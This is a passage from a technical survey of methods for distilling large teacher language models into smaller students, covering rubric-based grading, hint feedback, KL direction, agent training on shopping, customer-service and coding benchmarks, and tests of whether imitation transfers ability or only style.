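Suppose the teacher writes a good kind of answer 80% of the time and a bad kind 20% of the time, while the current student does the reverse. An ideal discriminator scores the good kind higher by $\log 16$, or 2.77. If the pool contains equal numbers of good and bad answers, mixing it in equal parts with the current student's answers reduces the difference to 2.01. The good kind still scores higher, but the reward depends less on one version of the student.

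In September 2026, Ma and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with the original GPT-5-Chat answers. Averaged over four sets of chat prompts, the pool added 1.0 to 2.0 points to the original method's score, depending on the student and on which of three open-weight models judged the answers. The original method's advantage over SFT was also more modest in these tests. With the Qwen student, it was 0.5, 0.1 and 1.9 points under the three judges.

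All these scores measure what a judge prefers in a chat answer. The discriminator rewards resemblance to the teacher, which is a poor substitute for correctness when the student is far behind. In a mathematics experiment with GPT-5.2-chat as the teacher, adversarial training raised Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2024 only from 24.2% to 27.5%. The gain was probably small because the discriminator could tell the two models apart so easily that it gave all the student's answers similarly low scores.

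### Scoring attempts against a rubric

That experiment comes from Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, who had the teacher grade the student's attempts instead. Their method, rubric-based distillation, dates from May 2026 and takes four steps for each prompt:

1. The teacher writes four answers and the student makes eight attempts.
2. The teacher reads all twelve and writes one list of 4 to 12 criteria, favoring merits that its own answers usually have and the student's usually lack. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 5.
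3. The teacher marks each attempt against every criterion, without seeing its own answers or knowing who wrote the attempt.
4. An attempt's reward is the weighted share of the criteria it meets, and the student trains on these rewards with the same kind of update as in RLVR.

One problem is to find when $n^3+3n^2+2n+1$ is divisible by 2024. It never is, because the first three terms sum to $n(n+1)(n+2)$, which is always even, so the expression is odd. The rubric gave 5 points for stating a final answer, 5 for noticing the parity argument, 4 for the factorization, 5 for coherent reasoning and 3 for not guessing. An attempt with the correct factorization but no parity argument received 17 of 22 points (0.77). Another, with a made-up derivation and a guess of 337, received 5 (0.23). When the teacher gave each attempt a single overall mark, the scores were much closer, at 0.70 and 0.55.

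Qwen3-4B can write a long reasoning trace before it answers, or answer directly. The table gives its scores, in percent, when it answers directly. HMMT is another mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and HealthBench has medical conversations.

| Test | Before training | Discriminator | Single mark | Rubric | GPT-5.2-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 24.2 | 27.5 | 62.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 |
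| AIME 2025 | 20.8 | 23.3 | 56.6 | 58.8 | 67.1 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 10.4 | 12.8 | 28.9 | 31.7 | 43.8 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 7.1 | 14.1 | 38.8 | 41.7 | 57.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 35.7 | 36.0 | 36.3 | 36.5 | 78.7 |
| HealthBench | 83.3 | 83.6 | 84.5 | 84.9 | 92.8 |

With rubrics, the student closed 72% of the gap to its teacher on AIME 2024 but only 2% on GPQA Diamond, even though it had trained on 20,000 science prompts.

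Much of the mathematics gain probably came from ability the student already had. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 70.4% on AIME 2024 when it could write a reasoning trace first, more than the 65.0% it scored after training without one. Training may mainly have taught it to do the same kind of working in its direct answers. When the student used a trace, training raised its scores less, from 70.4% to 75.4% on AIME 2024 and from 59.6% to 68.8% on AIME 2025. Gemma 3 4B, a student from another family, also improved much less. Its average over the four competition tests rose from 6.9% to 8.4%.

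### Text feedback against the teacher's probabilities

Hong and colleagues also compared rubrics with standard on-policy distillation, using an open-weight teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B, that could provide both kinds of feedback. The student and training problems were the same. These are averages over the four competition tests:

| Training | Score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | – |
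| SFT on the teacher's answers | 17.3 | 4.1% |
| On-policy distillation with probabilities | 32.8 | 42.1% |
| Rubrics, text only | 45.9 | 74.1% |
| Teacher | 56.5 | – |

The rubric method also reached on-policy distillation's best AIME 2024 score in 5.5 hours instead of 34.4. Text feedback can evidently work better than probabilities, but it is used to judge whether the student's answer is good rather than how likely the teacher would be to write the same words.

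To compare these signals, Hong and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen correct attempt scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. This happened 90% of the time with rubric scores but only 35% with the teacher's log-probabilities, which is worse than chance. However, these attempts came from students already trained with rubrics, whose correct answers had become less like the teacher's. On the untrained student's attempts, the figures were 86% and 66%, so the teacher's log-probabilities were usable at the start of training, though less reliable than rubric scores.

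The ablations, in which Hong and colleagues removed parts of the method, show how little most of its details matter. These are AIME 2024 scores with GPT-5.2-chat as the teacher:

| Feedback | Score |
|---|---|
| Full rubric method | 65.0 |
| Single overall mark, no rubric | 62.5 |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 60.8 |
| Rubric from the prompt and teacher answers | 61.4 |
| Rubric from the prompt and student attempts | 62.3 |
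| Full method, separate rubric for each attempt | 61.3 |
| Full method, scorer knows who wrote each attempt | 61.8 |
| Full method, one teacher answer instead of four | 47.1 |

One AIME 2024 problem is worth 3.3 points, so most of these differences amount to about one problem. A single mark from the teacher accounts for nearly all of the gain. The exception is the version with only one teacher answer, which did much worse than a rubric written without any. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the tendency of a rubric based on one solution to penalize other valid solutions. A developer who can't afford several answers per prompt should probably leave the teacher's answer out of the rubric.

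### Turning the teacher's hints into token-level feedback

The rubric experiments do not compare against ordinary RLVR, although they could have, because the mathematics problems have known answers. *EvoOPD* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) makes that comparison with Qwen3 students of three sizes. It also proposes a method that uses text from a closed teacher to correct particular words in the student's attempts.

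In their method, an automatic check first marks the student's attempts as right or wrong. For a wrong one, the teacher (Gemini 3.6 Flash) locates the mistake and writes a hint that doesn't reveal the answer. The student then computes the probability of its original words twice, with the hint in its prompt and without it. For the token $y_t$, a hint $z$ and the student's policy $\pi$, the difference is

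$$\delta_t=\log\pi(y_t\mid x,z,y_{<t})-\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

A clearly negative $\delta_t$ means the student would be less likely to write that token after reading the hint. If the token is also in the passage where the teacher found the mistake, training penalizes it more than the rest of the attempt. A misleading hint can't turn a wrong answer into a positive example, because the automatic check still decides which attempts to encourage. The teacher follows a list of rules about what sort of hint to give. At intervals during training, it proposes a revised list, which replaces the old one only if the resulting hints help the current student fix more of its errors.

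These are average scores in percent on competition mathematics and on programming:

| Student and task | Untrained | SFT | RLVR | Rubrics | Hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, mathematics | 7.8 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 22.6 | 25.0 |
| 4B, mathematics | 16.5 | 16.5 | 35.7 | 38.1 | 40.4 |
| 8B, mathematics | 16.4 | 16.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 46.9 |
| 1.7B, programming | 34.0 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 34.6 | 37.4 |
| 4B, programming | 44.0 | 43.9 | 46.0 | 45.6 | 47.5 |
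| 8B, programming | 48.3 | 48.3 | 51.9 | 49.1 | 53.3 |

For the 4B student, RLVR without a teacher provided most of the mathematics gain. In programming, RLVR beat rubrics at every student size, probably because running a program against tests is more reliable than having a model read it. A developer with a dependable check should therefore try RLVR before paying a teacher to grade attempts. Hints did beat RLVR, by 1.1 to 1.5 points in programming and 4.7 to 14.1 in mathematics.

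### How often each method calls the teacher

The methods differ greatly in what they require from a closed provider:

| Method | Teacher answers per prompt | Further calls per prompt during training |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, SODA, adversarial distillation | 1 | None |
| Single overall mark | None | 8, one per attempt |
| Rubrics | 4 | 1 to write the rubric, 8 to score the attempts |
| Hints | None | Up to one per wrong attempt, plus reviews of the rules |

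The adversarial method can reuse a fixed set of teacher answers, as Ma and colleagues did. It needs more local compute because it trains two models at once.

The teacher has to grade during training because it grades what the student has just written. One pass of the rubric method over about 17,000 problems takes about 221,000 teacher calls. Hong and colleagues estimate the total API cost at about $1,500. Zhu and colleagues used 187 million teacher tokens to train the 1.7B student on mathematics: 95 million of input, 9 million of visible output and 83 million of hidden reasoning. At the earlier example's price of $10 per million output tokens, the visible output and hidden reasoning would together cost about $920.

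A developer could buy only the answers from a closed teacher and have a local model do the grading. In the comparison with teacher probabilities, the open-weight 30B model wrote the answers and rubrics and did the scoring. A weaker grader may miss mistakes that the closed teacher would catch, however. If the closed teacher does the grading, the provider's restrictions on training may cover its grades as well as its answers, since the student learns from both.

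### Whether training on the student's own text is what helps

In both mathematics experiments, SFT on the teacher's answers barely changed the Qwen3 students, while methods that used the student's own attempts improved them greatly. But those methods also changed the kind of feedback. Rubrics, hints and RLVR all add a judgment of whether the answer is right, and standard on-policy distillation compares probabilities differently from SFT.

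Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, separated these factors in September 2026. Their students were Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, with teachers of 8B and 7B from the same families. The main experiments trained the Llama student on medical questions, science questions and Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The experimenters varied who wrote the training text, the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the direction of the KL divergence. Forward KL swaps the two models:

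$$\sum_v \pi_T(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_S(v)}.$$

SFT on the teacher's answers is a sampled version of forward KL on teacher-written text.

The source of the text made almost no difference to the best results, which averaged 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. Accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% for every combination of text source and learning rate with forward KL, but ranged from 35% to 72% with reverse KL. The learning rate largely determined how much the student forgot. At the lower rate, the student's average score on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points, while at a rate five times higher it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, even when the student trained on its own text.

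The direction of KL matters because the two gradients differ. Forward KL changes a token's score in proportion to $\pi_T(v)-\pi_S(v)$, so it corrects the student wherever the two models' probabilities differ. With reverse KL, the change also depends on how likely the student already is to write the token. Suppose the teacher gives "reject" a probability of 0.89, "approve" 0.1 and a format-breaking token 0.01, while the student gives them 0.001, 0.989 and 0.01. Forward KL then raises the score of "reject" about 100 times as strongly as reverse KL does. Reverse KL is therefore poor at teaching something the student almost never writes. It is also more sensitive to whose text is used for the comparison, and it worked best on text the student favored.

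On-policy training did have an advantage on harder problems. Students trained on three-number Countdown problems did better on four-number ones when the training used their own text, whichever direction of KL they used. But this lead didn't reliably last through later RLVR, and the best final results came from students that had first trained on the teacher's text.

The experiment's main limits are its small students, none larger than 1.5B parameters, and its short answers. The teacher's answers in the main experiments averaged 94 to 135 tokens, which leaves little room for errors to compound. In a further test on mathematics problems with answers averaging 622 tokens, training on the student's own text with reverse KL scored best, but each setting was run only once. The large gains in the rubric experiment don't contradict these results, because its students wrote attempts of up to 8,192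 tokens. For short answers, a developer with a closed teacher should first try SFT at a lower learning rate.

Being on-policy may also matter more when the teacher makes mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) studies a teacher that acts at random with probability $\eta$ at each step and otherwise takes the right action. Its theory shows that, in the worst case, the number of $T$-step demonstrations a student needs to do as well as an error-free teacher grows in proportion to $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$. With 2% noise, this multiplies the number by about 3 for 50 steps and about 25,000 for 500. Almost no 500-step demonstration is free of errors, and after an error the rest of the demonstration continues from a situation that a perfect teacher might never reach.

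If the noisy teacher instead labels each step of the student's own attempt, a wrong label affects only that step. The number of attempts needed then grows at most with the square of the length.

Sriraman and colleagues tested this with a 270M student and a 1B teacher on the GSM8K arithmetic problems. They sampled from the teacher so randomly that it solved none of the problems. The student also solved none after SFT or standard on-policy distillation. It learned to solve some with a variant that used reverse KL and had the student always write its most likely token during training. This noise is extreme, and the experiment used the teacher's probabilities, which a teacher that returns only text doesn't provide. With a closed teacher, one can also remove many of the spoiled demonstrations before training by checking their final answers.

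The theory requires only the teacher's chosen action at each step, which a closed model can return as text. Calling the teacher at every step is impractical when each step is a single token, but affordable when a step is a whole action, such as running a search or editing a file.

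## Training agents that act over many steps

An agent is a model that works through a task by taking actions, such as running a search, clicking a button or editing a file. After each action, the environment returns a result, and the model chooses its next action based on the whole history. Fixing one software bug can take up to 80 actions.

Each action changes what the student sees next. A wrong click can lead to a page the teacher never visited, where errors compound, and some actions, such as a purchase, are hard to undo. The reward also comes late. For example, if software tests run only after the last edit in a forty-action attempt and they fail, RLVR gives every action the same negative weight, even if only one was wrong.

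A developer has to decide whether to treat a single action, everything after a certain point, or the whole attempt as a positive example. In each case, the student trains only on text that a model wrote, and the environment's replies serve as context.

### One task, four training examples

Suppose the student has to buy a black wall lamp for under $40 from an online store. It searches for "black wall lamp". Nothing on the first page of results fits, but the student opens the page for a white lamp anyway. The teacher would have clicked "Next", and the second page of results has a suitable lamp.

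The teacher can also fail. In another attempt, it clicks "Next" but then buys a black table lamp. When the developer restarts the student from the second page, the student finds the right lamp and buys it. These attempts can produce four kinds of training example:

| Approach | Context | What the student learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a whole attempt | The task and the store's replies | The teacher's search, "Next", the click on the right lamp and "Buy now" |
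| Correcting a step | The task and the store's replies | Its own search, the teacher's "Next", and its own clicks from there |
| Using a failed teacher attempt | The task and the store's replies | The teacher's search and "Next", then its own clicks after the restart |
| Training on a critique | The task, its own search and wrong click, and a message that the click was a mistake | "I opened a white lamp, but the instruction asks for black", then "Next" |

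### Copying whole attempts

Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, tested copying on two sets of tasks in October 2026. WebShop is a simulated store where the agent has 30 actions to buy a product that meets every requirement. τ²-Bench has customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, with written policies to follow. The teacher was Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model. The scores are success rates in percent:

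| Model | WebShop, before | WebShop, after copying | τ²-Bench, before | τ²-Bench, after copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 19.1 | 24.5 | 50.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 16.4 | 42.4 | 53.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 15.0 | 47.8 | 53.3 |
| Teacher | 53.1 | – | 65.1 | – |

Copying the teacher helped all three students with customer service but made them much worse at shopping. They kept searching for new items until they ran out of actions, without buying anything. Zeng and colleagues think the students learned how the teacher explores but not when it stops. This is plausible because an attempt can contain many searches and clicks but only one purchase, and knowing when to buy requires checking the product against the request. The experiments did not test this directly.

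At least one student model has avoided this collapse on WebShop. In *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on 4,106 successful attempts by GPT-4. The student succeeded on 46.4% of test tasks, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4. Zeng and colleagues' students were smaller, and their training tasks came from only 100 shopping requests, which may have made it harder to learn when to stop.

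Adding failed attempts to the training data can cancel much of the benefit. When Lan and colleagues trained the student on all 11,338 of GPT-4's attempts, including the failures, it scored only 37.2%. In *SWE-OPD* (2026), the coding student Qwen3.5-9B scored lower after copying its teacher, Qwen3.6-27B. The training data included unsolved and cut-off attempts, which may explain part of the drop.

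A small training set containing only successful attempts can be enough to improve an agent. In *FACET* (2026), training on about 1,200 such attempts raised Qwen3.5-4B from 17.6% to 24.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, and Qwen3.5-9B from 27.3% to 35.6%.

### Correcting the student's first mistake

In *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026, first released September 2025) start with SFT on whole teacher attempts for 20% of the training tasks. The student then attempts the other 80% by itself, using a Python interpreter and a search engine.

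If the student's final answer is wrong, the teacher reads the whole attempt, finds the earliest wrong step and replaces it. The student continues from the replacement. If it goes wrong again, the teacher corrects the next mistake, up to five corrections. Only corrected attempts that succeed go into the training data, which filters out most bad corrections.

After SFT on half of these attempts, the student goes through reinforcement learning on the rest. Each new attempt starts just before the student's original mistake, so fewer steps separate an action from its reward. The student gets the full reward for a correct final answer. If the answer is wrong, it gets 0.5 for reproducing the teacher's correction, or 0.1 for a valid step that avoids the original mistake.

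The teacher was Qwen2.5-72B. The main tests covered mathematics and factual questions, and the harder search tasks were of a kind absent from training. These are average scores:

| Training | Eight main tests, Qwen2.5-7B | Four search tests, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Copying whole attempts | 43.0 | 22.8 |
| Corrected attempts | 46.1 | 25.4 |
| Corrected attempts, then reinforcement learning | 52.3 | 30.5 |
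| Teacher, without training | 51.1 | 27.3 |

Corrections alone closed 38% of the gap between the copying student and the teacher on the main tests. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, and the results depended on where in the task the student began each attempt. When it began at the start, it averaged 48.4.

Reinforcement learning also helped with tasks the student had failed even with the teacher's corrections. On 200 such tasks held back from training, the student solved 17.3% of the mathematics problems and 20.4% of the search problems after SFT, compared with 24.3% and 26.3% after reinforcement learning. Some of these successes may be luck, since the experimenters had picked tasks the student had failed, and a retry can succeed without training.

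When a task needed only one correction, that correction used an average of 811 tokens in mathematics and 1,260 in search, including the prompt. Even at the earlier example's output price of $10 per million for every token, a correction would cost about a cent.

### Coding agents and frontier teachers

In coding, the teacher can also take over and finish a task the student has started. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, December 2025) tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the teacher and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as the student. The student, which had already trained on 2,000 of Claude's attempts, started each task. Claude took over at a random point within the first 30 steps, without being told that another model had written the earlier ones. In one example, the student spent 29 steps failing to find a bug, and Claude then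 found and fixed it.

Lauffer and colleagues kept the attempts that passed the software tests and trained the student only on Claude's part. They measured the result on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source projects:

| Further training | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 whole attempts by Claude | 36.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 961 whole attempts | 39.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 2,000 whole attempts | 40.0% |
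| Takeovers, training on the student's steps too | 31.8% |
| Takeovers, without removing repetitive attempts | 36.4% |

Anthropic reported a score of 62.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at release, using its own agent software. By that figure, the best student closed about 28% of the gap, although scores on this test depend heavily on the setup. The developers of another 32B student, trained on about 5,000 of Claude's attempts, reported 40.2%, but Lauffer and colleagues measured 36.4% for the same model.

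Training on the student's own steps removed nearly all the benefit of the takeovers, even though every attempt had ended in success. Lauffer and colleagues also dropped repetitive attempts, in which the agent took the same action three times in a row or read files at least 20 times in a row. These made up only 3.6% of the data, but leaving them in lowered the score by 3.6 points. A passing test therefore isn't enough to show that an attempt is worth copying. *Software Engineering LLMs* (October 2026) reports a similar filter, which removed 317 of 4,889 attempts that had passed their tests.

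Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, compared takeovers with a version of DAgger. At each step, chance decides whether the student or the teacher acts, and the teacher acts less often as training goes on. The teacher labels every step, whoever acts. It was Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an open-weight model. The table shows the percentage of bugs fixed on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

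| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| RLVR | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Copying successful attempts | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Teacher takes over partway | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| Teacher labels every step | 27.3 | 29.8 |

The RLVR students trained on only 293 tasks, while the others trained on 2,338, so the table isn't a fair test of RLVR. Still, a student that fixes only 8% of bugs produces few successful attempts for RLVR to reinforce.

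Copying taught the 4B student, among other things, to finish its tasks. It submitted a fix for 52.1% of the tasks before training and 97.6% afterward. Copying therefore improved the same behavior that went wrong on WebShop. Labels on every step added another 4.4 points, or about 20 tasks, but they require a teacher call at each step.

Copying the teacher's habits more closely may not make a student much more successful. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a 32B student trained on Claude's attempts. The student used all the same types of action as Claude, but with less variety. Its successful attempts shared 20.4% of Claude's patterns of tool use, and its failed attempts shared 19.3%, a difference too small to explain much of the student's success.

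The teachers available now are much stronger than the ones in these experiments. *Software Engineering LLMs* cites a score of 95.4% on SWE-bench Verified for the open-weight GLM 5.3. As a teacher, GLM 5.3 produced passing attempts for 85.7% of 5,704 code-restructuring tasks. Developers can therefore get good demonstrations for training a coding agent without using a closed model.

### Useful actions from failed attempts

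Even a strong teacher fails some tasks, often the ones where the student most needs help. Lan and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 often made a sensible move on WebShop, such as checking the next page of results, but then failed the task for another reason. The student, trained only on successful attempts, tended to pick an unsuitable item from the first page.

To find GPT-4's useful actions, they restored the store to five evenly spaced points in each GPT-4 attempt and had the student finish from each one. If the student failed from the start but succeeded from a later point, they treated GPT-4's actions up to that point as useful. The training example combined those actions with the student's successful ending.

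The restarts also revealed harmful actions. If the student succeeded from one point but failed from the next, GPT-4 had probably made a mistake between them. When the student succeeded from a later restart, it trained on the actions that recovered from the mistake, but not on those that led to it.

The table shows success rates in percent for Llama 3 8B. "Own successes" means the student also trained on its own successful attempts at the same tasks, with six tries per task in each round.

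| Training | 11,338 GPT-4 attempts | 2,835 GPT-4 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Copying GPT-4's successes | 46.4 | 39.6 |
| Copying, plus own successes | 53.6 | 41.4 |
| Adding useful actions from failures | 58.4 | 46.8 |
| Adding GPT-3.5 attempts as well | 62.0 | 50.0 |

GPT-3.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as GPT-4. It succeeded on only 23.2% of the tasks, but its attempts still helped. The run that included them also used 11 tries per task instead of six, which may account for some of the gain.

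One successful restart is weak evidence that the teacher's actions helped, because a student with a 20% chance of success from any point would succeed at least once in five restarts 67% of the time. But luck doesn't seem to explain the overall result. In a separate test with one round of training, the student stayed below 40% with up to 11 tries from the start of each task, but reached 40% with one try from the start and one from the middle of a teacher attempt.

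*SWE-growth* (2026) provides some evidence that a weak teacher can help in coding too. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, fixed 192 of 688 bugs from a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, and the student fixed 195. After the student trained on tasks that only the teacher had solved, and then with reinforcement learning, it fixed 208. The gain of 13 could partly be chance, and much of it may have come from reinforcement learning.

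Lan and colleagues' method needs an environment that the developer can reset to an earlier state. This is simple with a simulated store or a copy of a code folder, but not with a live website or a real customer.

### Written critiques

A corrected action shows what to do in one situation but not why the student's choice was wrong. In Zeng and colleagues' own method, the teacher reviews every action in the student's attempts and, when it finds a mistake, writes a one-sentence critique in the first person, followed by the action the student should have taken. The wrong action stays in the context, and the student learns to write the critique and then the correction. The student also trains on its own correct actions, with a tenth of the weight. After training, it acts without the teacher or critiques.

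This avoided the WebShop collapse. The table shows the same students' success rates in percent when they trained on the corrected action, the critique, or both:

| Test and student | Correction only | Critique only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E2B | 54.6 | 60.3 | 65.3 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E4B | 59.2 | 59.5 | 62.6 |
| WebShop, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 31.6 | 54.8 | 58.9 |
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 E2B | 35.9 | 42.6 | 46.6 |
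| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 E4B | 49.7 | 53.2 | 52.1 |
| τ²-Bench, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 52.1 | 59.3 | 60.3 |

Students trained only on critiques never saw the right action for their mistakes, but they beat students trained only on corrections in every row. This is possibly because a student can learn a rule that applies to many products from a critique such as "I clicked Buy Now before selecting the requested color", while the correction may be a click on "black".

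All three students outscored their teacher on WebShop, probably because the teacher was given extra information for writing the critiques, namely the correct product and the options the student had to select. Gemma 4 31B itself improved from 53.1% to 61.0% after training on its own critiques.

On τ²-Bench, the teacher saw the reference actions and the grading criteria. When it did not see them, the two Gemma students scored 34.2% and 44.7% after training on both critiques and corrections, which is lower than they scored after training only on corrections from a teacher that did see them. Nemotron still scored 57.7%. A developer who uses a closed teacher should therefore include the known solution in its prompt and tell it not to mention that solution in the critique.

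Copying whole attempts worked slightly better than critiques for the Gemma students on τ²-Bench. An equal mix of the two raised their scores further, to 53.7% and 60.1%, but lowered Nemotron's to 56.0%. But critiques gave Nemotron a better start for reinforcement learning. After 300 steps, the version that began with critiques scored about five points higher than both the version that began with copying and the one that began untrained.

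Reviewing each action separately can be expensive. With 100 shopping requests, 16 attempts at each and up to 30 actions per attempt, the teacher might have to write up to 48,000 reviews for one student. A closed teacher could instead review a whole attempt in one call, as Lyu and colleagues' teacher does, though it may miss more mistakes.

### Repairing one type of mistake

In *Acquire, Repair, Preserve*, Li (August 2026) tried training a small student against only the mistake it kept making, using Qwen3.5-2B on 14 dialogue games. The overall score multiplies the average share of games played without breaking the rules by the average quality of play. SFT on 9,522 records of successful games raised the score from 13.05 to 43.85.

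The student still played Wordle badly, repeating guesses or giving words of the wrong length. Li built DPO pairs in which both answers followed the same dialogue. The preferred answer was the original move from a successful game, and the rejected answer was the same move with one of these errors inserted. This raised the overall score to 46.83 and stopped the repeated guesses, but the student began to invent words and write its answer twice. Pairs targeting these new errors lowered the score to 45.52, and pairs made from the student's own better and worse moves raised it to 48.52.

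After this Wordle training, the student still solved none of the three ordinary Wordle games in the development test. Its score rose on six of the 14 games, fell on three and stayed the same on five. One of the drops, from 80 to 60 in a game about identifying a described object, came from a single failure in five plays. Many of the other changes are just as uncertain.

The final test was larger, but it measured the combined effect of all the training. The student improved by about 33 points on each of two unfamiliar variants of Wordle. Its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 68.5 to 51.9, while its score on a set of reasoning problems rose from 0 to 30.5. The average over all the general tests barely changed, so it did not reflect the drop or the gain.

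Preference pairs made from whole dialogues did much more damage. They reduced the SFT model's overall score from 43.85 to 12.35, because the student began to write introductions before its moves and broke the games' format. Using only successful dialogues from stronger models as positives brought the score to 25.76, still far below the SFT model's.

Corrections from a frontier teacher did not help either. Li trained the student on 411 more pairs, 345 of them with corrections by GPT-5.5. The score of the student's best version fell from 50.43 to 46.35, and the SFT model's fell from 43.85 to 27.20. The two runs used different learning rates and numbers of passes, so they don't show which starting point is safer.

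## Testing whether the student gained ability or only style

A student trained on a stronger model's answers soon sounds like that model, and readers can mistake the resemblance for ability. Many did in early 2023, when developers trained small models on ChatGPT's answers and said the models nearly matched it. Vicuna's developers put their model at 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard.

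### The 2023 imitation study

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) checked these reports in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They used SFT to train GPT-2 (1.5B parameters) and LLaMA (7B and 13B) on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output, mainly conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared these students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

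On tests with definite answers, however, students trained on the broad mix of conversations did no better than before on general knowledge, factual questions or programming, and sometimes did worse. Scores didn't improve with more ChatGPT data, but they rose steadily as the base model grew from 1.5B to 13B parameters. Size wasn't the only difference between the base models, because the 1.5B model, GPT-2, was also older and trained on different data.

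The revised version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), measured how closely the students copied ChatGPT's style. The ChatGPT figures for lists and shared words compare two of ChatGPT's answers to the same prompt.

| Measure | LLaMA before training | After broad training | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |
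| Words shared with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Factual questions answered correctly (13B) | 20% | 15% | 31% |

In one example, the student's explanation of the difference between two reinforcement learning algorithms had the same form as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list and a closing paragraph, but it was wrong. A crowd worker without the relevant expertise could easily miss the error. The trends were the same when GPT-4 judged the answers instead of people.

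Narrow training worked much better. The 13B student scored 27% on the factual questions after training on 6,000 similar questions and answers that ChatGPT had written, which closed 64% of the gap.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded in 2023 that imitation was a false promise and that open-model developers should build better base models instead. In the 2024 version, they added that imitation is useful for teaching a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic output.

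### What later work overturned

From 2025, work with reasoning traces showed that imitation can greatly improve a small model's problem-solving. Guha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1.2 million examples from QwQ-32B, using only supervised fine-tuning. On three of the four held-out tests, the student's score rose from 8.0% to 53.3% (AIME 2025), from 2.0% to 42.7% (HMMT), and from 16.3% to 51.7% (recent programming problems). Its score fell from 12.7% to 10.2% on the fourth, a set of multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers specialist knowledge in many fields.

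More data also helped this time. An earlier 7B model in the series, trained on about 17,000 examples, scored 14.3% on AIME 2024, slightly below the untrained student's 15.0%. Later versions scored 29.3% with 114,000 examples, 60.7% with about a million and 69.0% with 1.2 million, although the teacher and the source of the questions also changed.

These results are consistent with parts of the 2023 study. Qwen2.5-7B was a much better base model than LLaMA. Gudibande and colleagues also said that broad imitation would take far more data, and even at only 1,000 tokens per example, 1.2 million examples would contain eight times as much text as the largest 2023 set. The later work gives no reason to trust a reader's impression of a fluent answer.

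Style and ability are harder to separate when the student trains on reasoning traces. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that a student trained on a teacher's traces often wrote words such as "wait" and "maybe", which almost never appeared in the output of a 32B model trained with reinforcement learning alone. These words may be a mannerism, or they may mark points where the student tries another approach.

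Students can copy the length of a teacher's reasoning traces without learning when length is useful. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six students of DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5B to 70B, with ordinary chat versions of the same models. The students averaged 90.0% accuracy on reasoning tasks, against 85.7% for the chat versions, but used about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer. The students were also worse at matching effort to difficulty. The correlation between the length of a model's working and the time people took on the same problem was 0.64 for the teacher, 0.53 for the chat versions and 0.34 for the students.

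### Level with the teacher in chat, far behind in mathematics

The 2023 mistake is still easy to make. Ye and colleagues tested generative adversarial distillation, which rewards a student when a second model scores its answers as similar to the teacher's. In their tests, Qwen2.5-14B matched GPT-5-Chat. The table shows the scores GPT-4o gave the answers and their average length in tokens, on held-out chat prompts and a separate set of 80 questions.

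| Model | Chat score | Chat length | Separate set score | Separate set length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 50.0 | 322 | 50.0 | 475 |
| Student after SFT | 50.6 | 319 | 49.7 | 403 |
| Student after adversarial training | 52.1 | 439 | 51.6 | 500 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 51.7 | 329 | 49.9 | 379 |

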